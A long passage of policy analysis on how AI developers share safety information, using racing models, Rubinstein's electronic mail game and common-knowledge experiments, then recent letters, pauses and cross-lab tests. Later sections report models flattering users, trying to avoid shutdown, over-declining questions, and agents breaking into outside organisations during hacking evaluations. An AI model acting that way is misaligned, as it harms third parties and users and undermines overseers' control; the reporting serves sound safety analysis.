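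Besides sharing information, INPO has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can impose meaningful penalties. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be why observers generally consider INPO more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme.

The example may overstate how hard it is to cooperate. Developers release models repeatedly, so a firm that takes advantage of its competitor this year can expect retaliation next year. Being first may also be worth less than in the example, since a later entrant can learn from the leader's mistakes. If releasing alone were worth 3 − h instead of 5 − h, each firm would want to delay whenever the other did, even without a warning.

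### Learning how strong a rival is

Safety information can include evidence of a competitor's strength, which may affect developers differently from a warning about danger. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) concluded in *Racing to the Precipice* that teams racing to build powerful AI may take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities.

In their model, each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and some maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first, so extra precautions slow a team down. The first AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's level of safety. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Here e is enmity, and at e = 1 a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

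Suppose there are two teams, e and µ both equal 1, and neither team knows any team's capability, even its own. If a team reduces its safety s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by the same amount, and winning instead of losing is worth s. But the team also takes on more risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = 1/2, so the probability of disaster is also 1/2.

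If both teams know both capabilities, the leader keeps its safety level no higher than its lead, because otherwise the other team could overtake it by taking fewer precautions. The two capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, which are on average 1/3 apart, so the leader's safety averages 1/3 and the probability of disaster rises to 2/3.

Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". But there is also an intermediate case, in which each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

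| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Frontier developers test their own models, so they are probably closer to the middle column than to the left one. Comparing the middle column with the right one shows the effect of sharing. In the first row, sharing makes no difference, because all the extra risk comes from each team learning its own capability. In the second row, where the teams are less hostile, sharing makes a disaster less likely. Sharing makes a disaster more likely only in the third row, where the teams are hostile and capability matters more than cutting corners.

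Developers can influence enmity. In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building human-level general AI before it did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A company that would keep such a promise has almost no enmity towards that project, and would have little reason to cut corners on safety if it learned that the project was slightly ahead.

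The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied a similar race between states in which luck also affects who wins. A 2022 draft of their paper describes two opposing effects of making capabilities public. Competitors who learn they are far apart compete less, while those who learn they are close cut safety drastically. Public knowledge makes the race more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead almost guarantees victory.

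None of this applies to most of what developers share, because the teams in these models already know how dangerous it is to skimp on safety and learn only who is ahead. A jailbreak signature reveals almost nothing about who is ahead, but a notice about a capability of concern can reveal a good deal. If B learns from the notice that A is only slightly ahead, B may speed up its work as well as worry about the capability. A could reveal less about its position by leaving out the model's name and score, as it might already do for legal reasons.

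### Safer technology and bolder deployment

A warning raises a developer's estimate of h, while a shared defence, such as a patch or a better safeguard, lowers h itself. Suppose h is 2.2, so A and B both delay and get 4 each. If A then shares a partial fix that cuts h to 0.8, both release and get 1.2 each. They are worse off because the harm had kept each of them from releasing. Even a perfect fix would leave them with only 2 each.

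Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found this kind of risk compensation in a more detailed model. Two states race to use a new military technology, and their knowledge of it grows over time. In each period, a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but a greater risk of causing a disaster that would hurt both states.

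In one of their examples, one state starts ahead, and enmity is fairly low. What the states do depends on the chance that the most powerful version causes a disaster each time a state uses it:

- Above about 20%, neither state uses the technology while one is ahead. If the other catches up, both use the weaker version.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind waits, and both use the most powerful version only if they draw level.
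- Below about 17%, both always use the most powerful version they have.

Suppose researchers improve the technology so that the chance of disaster from each use falls from just over 20% to just under 17%. The states then go from great caution to none, which raises the chance that the race eventually ends in disaster. Further improvements reduce the overall risk, because the states are already as reckless as they can be.

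These figures describe the safest outcome the states could settle into for each level of risk. Stafford and colleagues note that the states could sometimes settle into a more dangerous one. In a middle range, a state holds back from the riskier technology only if it expects the other to do the same, much like the developers when h is between 1 and 2.

The model was built for states seeking a decisive advantage, so its percentages don't carry over to companies selling software, though its mechanism might. If developer B is holding back an AI model because of a flaw and developer A supplies a partial fix, B may release the AI model with the flaw only partly fixed. But if B has already released it, or would have released it anyway, the fix only makes it safer. Most exchanges of jailbreaks that work on public AI models fall into this second case.

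Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait until they can make a powerful technology much safer, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. They don't claim that sharing safety research is generally harmful. Waiting makes more sense for research on unreleased systems than for a patch, because delaying a patch leaves people exposed to a flaw that attackers may already know about.

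Sharing can also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a deal in which the leader in a race shares some of its discoveries, and the state that is behind agrees not to pursue a particular dangerous technology. Both keep to the deal because it serves their interests. The shared knowledge gives the state that is behind a reason to hold back even if it contains no warning, because that state would lose access by breaking the deal.

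### Knowing how bad it is and knowing where the line is

Laboratory experiments on climate cooperation show that some facts about a danger change behaviour much more than others. In Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, 400 students in Germany played a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Each chip bought earned every member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than a threshold number of chips, every player lost €15. The players announced proposals and non-binding pledges before choosing how many chips to buy.

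The researchers ran four versions with ten groups each. In the simplest, everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips, and eight of the ten groups reached it. In each of the two that failed, one player bought far fewer chips than promised. In another version, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten groups succeeded. So the players cooperated just as well when they didn't know exactly how bad the catastrophe would be.

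Groups did much worse when they didn't know where the threshold was. In the other two versions, it could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and all 20 groups missed it. On average they bought fewer than 80 chips, compared with about 151 when everything was certain. When the threshold was known, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when it was uncertain, most bought fewer than they had pledged.

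The players' incentives explain most of this. If the threshold is 150 and the others have bought 135 chips, a player can spend €6 on the last 15 and avoid losing €15. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more €1 chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by at most one percentage point, which is worth €0.15. The chip also earns the player €0.05, so a selfish player won't buy it, because it would return at most €0.20 for the €1 spent.

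The same arithmetic predicts how precise the information has to be. If the range is only ten chips wide, an extra chip is worth €1.55, so buying it pays. If the range is 20 wide, the chip is worth only €0.80. The dividing line is a range of 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 students:

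| Possible threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 removed four-fifths of the uncertainty, but no group was safe. Similarly, developers could learn a lot about a danger from one another and still not know enough to make holding back worthwhile.

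In these experiments the players knew from the start how precise their information was, but a safety warning usually arrives after developers have made plans. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment on warnings that arrive partway through, with 240 people in Australia who played in groups of six over ten rounds. Each player started with $40, and if the group's contributions didn't reach a threshold by the end, everyone lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, but before round six some of these groups unexpectedly learned that it lay in a smaller range.

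| What the groups knew | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 throughout | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 before round six | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 before round six | 70% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. But with only ten groups of each kind, the difference between 30% and 70% wasn't statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups with the precise warning reached $132, which would have guaranteed their safety, even though this would have cost each player just $22 over the whole game.

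These results support sharing precise information about where danger begins, such as which test result shows that a model can do serious damage. They provide less evidence about whether developers would then hold back. The players had equal resources and small stakes, and each contribution brought the group closer to safety. With AI, one developer could cause the disaster alone, even if five others delayed.

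It may also be impossible to find a threshold that everyone accepts. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted a limit based on science because a political one wouldn't have been credible. A developer chooses the capability thresholds in its own safety policy and can change them. If A shares its threshold with B, B learns where A intends to become more careful. But unlike players who missed the threshold in the experiments, B doesn't automatically lose anything by crossing that line, so it still needs another reason to stop there.

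## Whether each developer knows what the others know

A developer that will delay only if its rivals do has to guess what they will do, while they make the same guess about it. Even if all of them know about a hazard, each one's guess depends on whether it thinks the others know and what it thinks they expect it to do.

The philosopher David Lewis analyzed this problem in *Convention* (1969), a book about how customs can hold without anyone agreeing to them. Van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and Verbrugge (2009), in *Common Knowledge and Common Belief*, credit him with the first formal analysis of common knowledge. They imagine a driver who has just come out of the Channel Tunnel on the British side and meets another car on a one-lane road. The two could crash even though both know that people drive on the left in Britain. If he thinks she has forgotten that she is no longer in France, he may move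 to the right to avoid her, and if she suspects this, she should move to the right too.

Lewis didn't think people need to hold an endless series of thoughts in their heads to avoid this. On his account, a group has common knowledge of a fact if there is some state of affairs that:

- everyone has reason to believe is the case;
- gives everyone reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe it is the case;
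- gives everyone reason to believe the fact.

When two security teams discuss a jailbreak on a call, each can see that the other has the information. If they reason in much the same way, each can then work out as many layers of "she knows that he knows" as the situation requires. Separate emails to each firm don't give them this shared basis.

### An unreliable channel

Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that even a long exchange of confirmations can be very different from a call. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through his argument with numbers, and the argument also applies to developers A and B and their choice between delay and release.

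Suppose the hazard is either absent (h = 0) or real (h = 1.5). With the same payoffs as before, a firm should release if the hazard is absent, whatever the other firm does. If the hazard is real, it should delay only if it thinks the other firm is more than 50% likely to delay.

Only A can test for the hazard. If A finds it, A's computer sends B a notice. B's computer automatically confirms the notice, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive. Then both firms decide. Each message fails with a small probability, ε. If ε is 1%, the computers send 100 messages on average, counting the one that fails.

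1. If A finds no hazard, A releases.
2. Suppose B has received nothing. Either there is no hazard and A will release, or A's notice went astray. If there is no hazard, B gains 2 by releasing instead of delaying. If there is one, B loses at most 0.5 by releasing. With ε at 1%, B should release unless it was already more than about 99.7% sure that the hazard was real.
3. Suppose A has found the hazard and sent the notice, but has heard nothing back. Either the notice failed, which has probability ε, or it arrived and B's confirmation failed, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. The chance that the notice failed is therefore ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε), which simplifies to 1/(2 − ε). This is just over half, or 50.25% if ε is 1%. If the notice failed, B releases, by step 2. So A can't think B is more than 49.75% likely to delay, and A releases.
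4. Suppose B has received the notice and confirmed it, but has heard nothing more. The chance that B's confirmation failed is again 1/(2 − ε). If it did, A is in the position described in step 3 and releases. So B releases.
5. The same reasoning applies to A if it has received one confirmation, to B if it has received two messages, and so on without end.

Neither firm ever delays, even if a thousand messages have arrived. Each gets 0.5, but would have got 4 if both had delayed. A more reliable network doesn't help, because as ε shrinks, the chance that a firm's own last message failed falls toward one half but never below it.

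If the firms had learned about the hazard on a call, their common knowledge of it would have made a joint delay possible. But both could still have released, since at this level of harm each firm does best by matching the other.

### What the result depends on

A slightly worse hazard is enough to break the chain, although both firms might still release. At h = 1.5, a firm has to be just over 50% sure of the other, and by step 3, A can be at most 49.75% sure. At h = 1.6, a firm needs to be only 40% sure, so A could delay after an unanswered notice, and B could delay on receiving one. The encyclopedia's version has a wider margin because its players need to be more than two-thirds sure of each other, which would correspond to a hazard of about 1.33 here.

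The chain also depends on the case in step 1, in which A will certainly release. Every later step relies on the fear that the other firm is one step closer to that case. If the hazard could never be absent, the argument would have no first step.

The example also requires both firms to reason flawlessly through every step, to expect each other to do so, and to decide only once. A real developer that delays can watch for its rival's launch and respond a week later, so it risks less by waiting than in the example.

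The strangest assumption is that the computers keep confirming, because the firms would do better with fewer messages. If A sends one notice and nobody replies, A is 99% sure that the notice arrived, so it can delay. B knows that A has found the hazard, so it can delay too. When the hazard is real, both delay 99% of the time. If B sends one confirmation and the exchange stops there, both can delay about 98% of the time. If there is no limit on confirmations, the firms never delay. However, *Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of the game, finds that Rubinstein's result still holds with more realistic timing, and may hold when the players choose whether to communicate.

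Emails between large companies rarely get lost, but a notice can easily fail to reach the person who decides on a launch, so ε, the chance that a message doesn't get through, is larger than any mail server's failure rate. Sending test results only to B's safety staff reduces A's legal risk but makes this problem worse, because it gives A good reason to think that B's product planners don't know the results.

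### What people do instead

People are not this logical. Thomas and colleagues' *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014) tested how people choose when they know different amounts about a partner. It reports four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

The players were butchers and bakers in a market. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small but certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger one, which she would get only if the butcher made hot dogs. The butcher would want to make hot dogs only on days when their price was high. The researchers varied how the players learned the price:

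- Private knowledge. A messenger told the baker the price, and she had no idea what the butcher knew.
- Shared knowledge. She knew that the butcher knew the price too. In one version, he didn't know that she knew. In another, he knew that she knew, but he didn't know that she knew this.
- Common knowledge. A loudspeaker announced the price to the whole market.

Kyle Thomas, the lead author, gave round figures for the results in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015). His co-author Steven Pinker gave slightly different figures in a talk reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*.

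| What players had | Tried to work together, in Thomas's account | Tried to work together, in Pinker's account |
|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge | About 15% | About 10% |
| Shared knowledge | About 50% | Just under half |
| Common knowledge | About 85% | About 90% |

If the players had reasoned strictly, nobody who had heard only from a messenger would have taken the risk. A baker with private knowledge should expect the butcher to play safe. If she knows that he knows the price, but also that he thinks only he knows it, she should expect him to play safe for the same reason, and the argument repeats with each extra layer of knowledge. Yet about half of the players with shared knowledge took the risk. Rubinstein's chain therefore predicts behaviour poorly, but the loudspeaker still made a large difference. Thomas said the pattern held when the researchers changed the payouts or the number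 of players.

De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues (2019) reviewed evidence from several areas of social life in *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* and concluded that people are highly sensitive to whether they have common knowledge. In some experiments, players imagined themselves as hunters who could pursue large prey together or small prey alone. They were more likely to pursue the large prey after a public smoke signal than after a series of one-way messages.

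*Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) reports a study in which 60 people read short stories, such as one about a car crash that two neighbours, Edward and Sally, either see together or learn about separately. When the neighbours saw the crash together, participants were on average 88% certain that Edward believed it had happened, and still 73% certain that he held a belief with six layers of "she knows that I know". Participants then read a sentence with 18 layers, which nobody could follow. If the neighbours had seen the crash together, 63% of participants agreed that such a belief was justified however many layers it had, compared with 23% if only Sally knew that both of them knew. This is close to Lewis's idea. People notice that something happened in the open and infer that any number of layers would be justified,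 without counting them.

The same shortcut can cause them problems. In Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet's *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020), 802 people played a game about two colleagues who arrive at work ten minutes apart and would like to have coffee together. They have time for the canteen only if both arrive before 9:00, and each knows only their own arrival time. Someone who arrives at 8:50 should go straight to the office, because the colleague may be arriving at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 should then do the same, because the colleague may arrive at 8:50 and go straight to the office. The same reasoning applies to every earlier arrival time, so neither colleague should ever go to the canteen.

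Players who ended up in different places received a penalty up to 921 times as large as the one for meeting in the canteen. Even so, they kept trying to meet there with very little shared knowledge, even after being penalized for it. Bolander and colleagues describe common knowledge as necessary for *safe* coordination, which seems right. Developers might well delay after two or three reassuring messages, but one could then find that it had delayed alone.

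Common knowledge can also make people less likely to act. When everyone knew that everyone knew help was needed, participants in *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (2016) showed the classic bystander effect, in which people leave it to others to help. A jailbreak that works on all the leading models could have a similar effect. If one firm's research would be enough to fix it for everyone, each firm may wait for another to pay for that research.

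Some philosophers doubt that common knowledge matters this much. *Uncommon Knowledge*, a dissertation, argues against its importance in explaining social behaviour. A milder requirement, common p-belief, could also have most of the same effect. People have common p-belief in a fact if each is at least p sure of it, each is at least p sure that the others are, and so on. *Beyond unison*, a paper about people making music together, notes that if p is close to 1, this supports roughly the same behaviour as common knowledge. Firms could therefore coordinate a joint delay without being certain of anything, for example if they were 95% sure that everyone on a call was listening. In the electronic mail game, by contrast, each firm is nearly sure of many layers but only about 50% sure of the last one, and that doubt carries back through the earlier layers.

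### Could common knowledge of the danger be enough?

One hopeful argument is that common knowledge could restrain AI developers even without regulation. Drivers stop at red lights partly to avoid a fine, but mostly because they trust other drivers to know the rule and follow it. People don't eat unknown wild mushrooms, even though no police force stops them. Developers, however, race partly because each believes that somebody will build extremely powerful AI anyway, so it might as well be them.

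Suppose every developer understood that an AI nobody could control would destroy everyone's future, including its builder's, and knew that the others understood this too. None would want to build it or have to fear that a rival was about to. The belief that such an AI is inevitable would no longer be self-fulfilling. On this argument, safety researchers should work out exactly how an AI becomes uncontrollable, so that developers can recognise when they are near a red line.

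But the mushroom and the red light are different kinds of example. The mushroom is like Grace's sand because people avoid it whether or not they know what others know. A driver at a crossroads does depend on other drivers, but the common knowledge that helps her is of a *rule* about who stops. If all the drivers had common knowledge only that collisions are deadly, they still wouldn't know who should go first.

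Similarly, if it were common knowledge that h is 1.5, neither A nor B could infer from that whether the other will delay. The argument therefore works best when the danger is so great that the firms hardly need common knowledge of it. For lesser dangers, they also need to know each other's intentions.

Common knowledge of a danger may be impossible to reach, because it requires every developer to believe that the danger exists. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control, and a developer that thinks the risk is small won't be restrained by learning that its competitors think it is large. It might even see an opportunity. One such developer could be enough to cause a disaster, so even people who find the argument convincing tend to want some regulation as well, such as controls on access to computing power.

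An AI developer can't see inside a rival's data centre to check whether the rival has stopped training a model. Experts who spoke to Nolan (2026) for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* said AI companies therefore want neutral, government-backed guidance, which could be used to verify that a slowdown was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at once.

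### Notices, meetings and public reports

The ways developers share safety information differ in how much each firm learns about the others.

| Channel | What the firms know about one another | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential notice | B knows that A knows, and A knows that B knows if B replies | Any assurance about the last message, or about who at B has read it |
| Members' meeting | Everyone present has common knowledge of what they all heard | The people who weren't there, often including those who decide on launches |
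| Public report | Any firm could have read it | Whether the others did read it, and whether they believed it |
| Public letter with signatures | Everyone can see who signed | What the signatories' companies will do |

A confidential notice through the Frontier Model Forum puts the firms in roughly the position of A and B in the electronic mail game, although the Forum could tell each firm who else has opened the notice. This doesn't matter for a patch, but for a delay the firms would have to act on only a few layers of knowledge about what the others know and take a risk, as half of the butchers and bakers did.

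The obvious remedy is a **members' meeting** that everyone attends. *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's result still holds for groups of players who meet publicly but never all at once. If A, B and C met on Monday, and C, D and E on Tuesday, A couldn't be sure how D had interpreted the news. A full meeting would give the firms common knowledge of a hazard, but not of one another's plans unless somebody stated them. Competition law discourages rivals from sharing such plans in private.

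A public report may create less common knowledge than its name suggests. *Beyond unison* distinguishes between information that everyone could perceive, information that each person knows the others have perceived, and common knowledge. A PDF on a website may belong only to the first category. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker describe a similar case, in which neighbours each peer through a crack in the curtains and see someone vandalising the courtyard. They all know about the vandalism, but none of them knows who else was looking. Developers that privately run the same test on their own models and get the same alarming result are in much the same position.

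To create common knowledge, an event has to be visible, and people have to see that others can see it too. A report that leads the news would do this far better than one that a few specialists download. A developer could also announce publicly that it will delay if its rivals do. This would give all of them the same information at once, with less legal risk than telling them privately. A registry like Mengesha's could do something similar for the firms that can read its filings.

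### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies tried to create common knowledge by publishing a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The subscribers suing four of those companies now cite it as evidence. "Pacing the Frontier" warns that AI systems may soon automate AI research faster than people can understand or control the results, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but doesn't ask any company to slow down now.

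Akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, copied the list of signatories that day. It had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total had reached 1,324 by the time the programmer Simon Willison wrote about the letter. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

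John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI company, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He added that he would like the companies to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, went further, writing that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the US and the various companies see that all the others also think they need to slow down. Mathieu Lariviere, a project manager at Meta, called solving the risks "fundamentally a coordination problem, not a knowledge problem".

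Klingner and Lariviere could both be right, depending on the value of h. Lariviere is right if h is below 1, because each firm would release even if it knew that the others would delay. If h is between 1 and 2, the coordination problem is a knowledge problem, because each firm would delay if it knew that the others would too.

The letter suits Schulman's modest purpose. Before it came out, a researcher at OpenAI might have worried about the pace of progress and suspected that people at Anthropic did too. Now each can look up the other's name and knows that the other can do the same. But the wording limits their common knowledge to the signatories' view that a slowdown might one day be necessary and that the tools for it don't exist. They still don't know what would make any company slow down, for how long, or on what conditions.

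The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* uses the signatories' comments to show that they don't agree on much beyond that. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good if people attempt it carelessly, but he signed because he would rather they planned it than improvised it in a crisis. Dylan Moore of OpenAI supports having the tools but doesn't want the US to slow down while its competitors advance.

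The letter may even make each firm less confident that its rivals would wait, because people who build the models have now said publicly that companies are under pressure not to slow down alone. This is useful for persuading a government to step in, but it gives B no reason to expect A to hold back in the meantime.

Employees can't commit their employers either, and Stephanie Chan of Google wrote that she had signed in a personal capacity. OpenAI went a little further when its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters the next day that the company had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI and had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He said pacing was "in everyone's interest". Rivals could therefore be fairly sure of OpenAI's opinion, but not of what it would do if one of them launched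 first.

On September 4, more than five weeks after the letter, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026).

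## Whether developers have acted differently after sharing

The third condition is that a developer has done something it would not have done alone. A letter showing rivals what thousands of people think about slowing down does not by itself meet this condition. Outsiders can't observe what a developer would have done otherwise, so the best evidence is often what it knew when it acted and what its rivals were doing at the time.

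### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results in August. Felstead classes the exercise as cross-red-teaming, in which developers probe one another's models for dangerous behaviour. He writes that the practice can reveal blind spots unique to a single company.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for tendencies such as flattering users, helping with misuse and trying to avoid being shut down. OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did as well as Anthropic's models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests. All the models except o3 flattered users to some degree, including Anthropic's.

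OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at deciding which instruction to follow when instructions conflicted, but that o3 and o4-mini resisted jailbreaks better. In tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which kept them from inventing answers but also made them less useful.

The companies shared access as well as results. Each relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could run its tests. Anyone can pay to use a public model, but neither company could have tested the other's models with those safeguards relaxed without the other's consent. If each agreed only because the other did, the access meets the third condition, and the exercise was coordination under the argument from agreement. Both companies could expect to benefit from an independent test, and because both published their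 results, each knew what the other had learned.

Later changes in either company's models are much harder to find. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5, which it had launched on August 7, was less prone to flattery and made-up facts and harder to misuse. These improvements overlap with the problems Anthropic had found. But GPT-5 came out only weeks after the tests, so OpenAI must have done most of the work earlier. It had also known about the flattery since at least April, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of it. OpenAI might well have made the same improvements without Anthropic's tests, in which case they aren't a change even against the uninformed baseline.

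If Anthropic's results did lead OpenAI to fix something, that would be like B's patch in the running example, since OpenAI would want to fix a flaw in its own product whatever Anthropic did. A company holding back a new model until its rival had tested it would be better evidence of adjustment. This exercise couldn't provide that evidence because all the models were already on sale.

### Watching for copied models

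The best-known use of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) to share information is for detecting adversarial distillation, which is also the use with the least clear connection to safety. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say the companies are looking for distillation attempts that violate their terms of service. Violating a company's terms of service isn't a hazard in itself.

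The companies argue on safety grounds that imitations of their models could threaten national security. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) reports this concern alongside a reply from Chinese state media, which saw the information sharing as evidence of American "anxiety over China's rapid progress". Both could be right, since a model that is dangerous to copy is probably also commercially valuable to competitors.

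The companies would probably share the same information even if the copy had every safeguard of the original, because a safe copy at a tenth of the price would still take their customers. This suggests a commercial motive, but the information could still be useful for safety. A warning about a copier's methods is safety information if the copier is sending thousands of questions about breaking into computer networks, but it is mostly commercial if the copier only wants to imitate a model's writing style.

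A bill by US Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The senators therefore seem to consider all of these exchanges worth protecting, though not necessarily for the same reason.

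Catching copiers benefits the three companies, though not necessarily the public. The companies have not made public how much they have told one another.

The most likely change in behaviour is that a company blocks an account after a tip from a rival. The company wouldn't have blocked the account without the information, but it would have done so if it had found the information itself. For example, if Anthropic knows that a customer is copying Claude, it has reason to block that customer even if OpenAI doesn't block them.

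The sharing itself is a better candidate for coordination. Suppose each of three companies investigates anyone who sends it more than 100,000 suspicious requests a month, and a copier sends 60,000 to each. No company sees enough to investigate, but their combined records show 180,000. Each company's records are little use to it without the others', so it has a reason to share them if the others do the same. It is unclear whether the real exchange works like this or how many copiers it has stopped.

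### Two pauses in one summer

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, during a test of their hacking skills. The break-in prompted OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier-model development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on hold until August 28.

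On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Two rivals paused in the same summer, each after finding that its own models had broken into other people's systems. Each had a strong reason to stop even if its rival carried on, so the pauses look like what Keohane calls harmony. Rivals would also both pause under the coordinated pausing scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed, but in that scheme the second developer pauses because of a discovery about the first developer's model.

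By the end of August, each company could read about the other's incidents, and both presumably benefited from fixing their own. We don't know whether one company's pause made the other's easier. A developer that stops for two weeks loses fewer customers if its main competitor has also slowed down. The companies might therefore have paused for longer than either would have alone, without discussing it. We'd need internal records from before they restarted to find out.

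Anthropic's next delay gives a clearer comparison. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his essay, reports the details:

- Anthropic moved the start from November to January to improve the model's security and alignment. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then.
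- No safety or security incident prompted the delay.
- Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse.
- A newly trained model that advances the frontier can't help with research on future models for its first 14 days, except for safety work.

Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, so Anthropic held back while a major competitor was launching. In the earlier example of delay and release, a firm behaves this way when h, the harm it expects to suffer from releasing, is above 2 and delaying is the better choice whatever its rival does.

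On the strict view, one of the more costly delays on record isn't coordination. The subscribers suing the AI companies rely on the argument that no developer would slow down alone, and this delay weakens it.

Anthropic may have had reasons besides the danger to the public. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. A company could delay partly to keep these employees from leaving. That would still be the company's own reason, unless the employees would have left only because a rival was being more careful.

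Google's four releases came before Amodei's announcement, so the delay isn't evidence of how Google responds to restraint. A better test will be whether any competitor slows down in the weeks after the announcement and says why.

### From a conditional pause to a matched pledge

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be willing to pause if other developers verifiably did the same. So far this hasn't changed what anyone does, because no other developer has met the condition.

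Amodei's November essay may also have made the commitment less persuasive. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes him calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic could be willing to join a verified pause while doubting that anyone can arrange one, but rivals now have more reason to doubt that it would really stop.

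The September pledge had a quicker effect. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reproduces the post in which Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that the evaluators could enter the company's offices, use its systems and read its internal risk assessments. They could examine both the finished models and how Anthropic trains them, and publish what they find, with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security.

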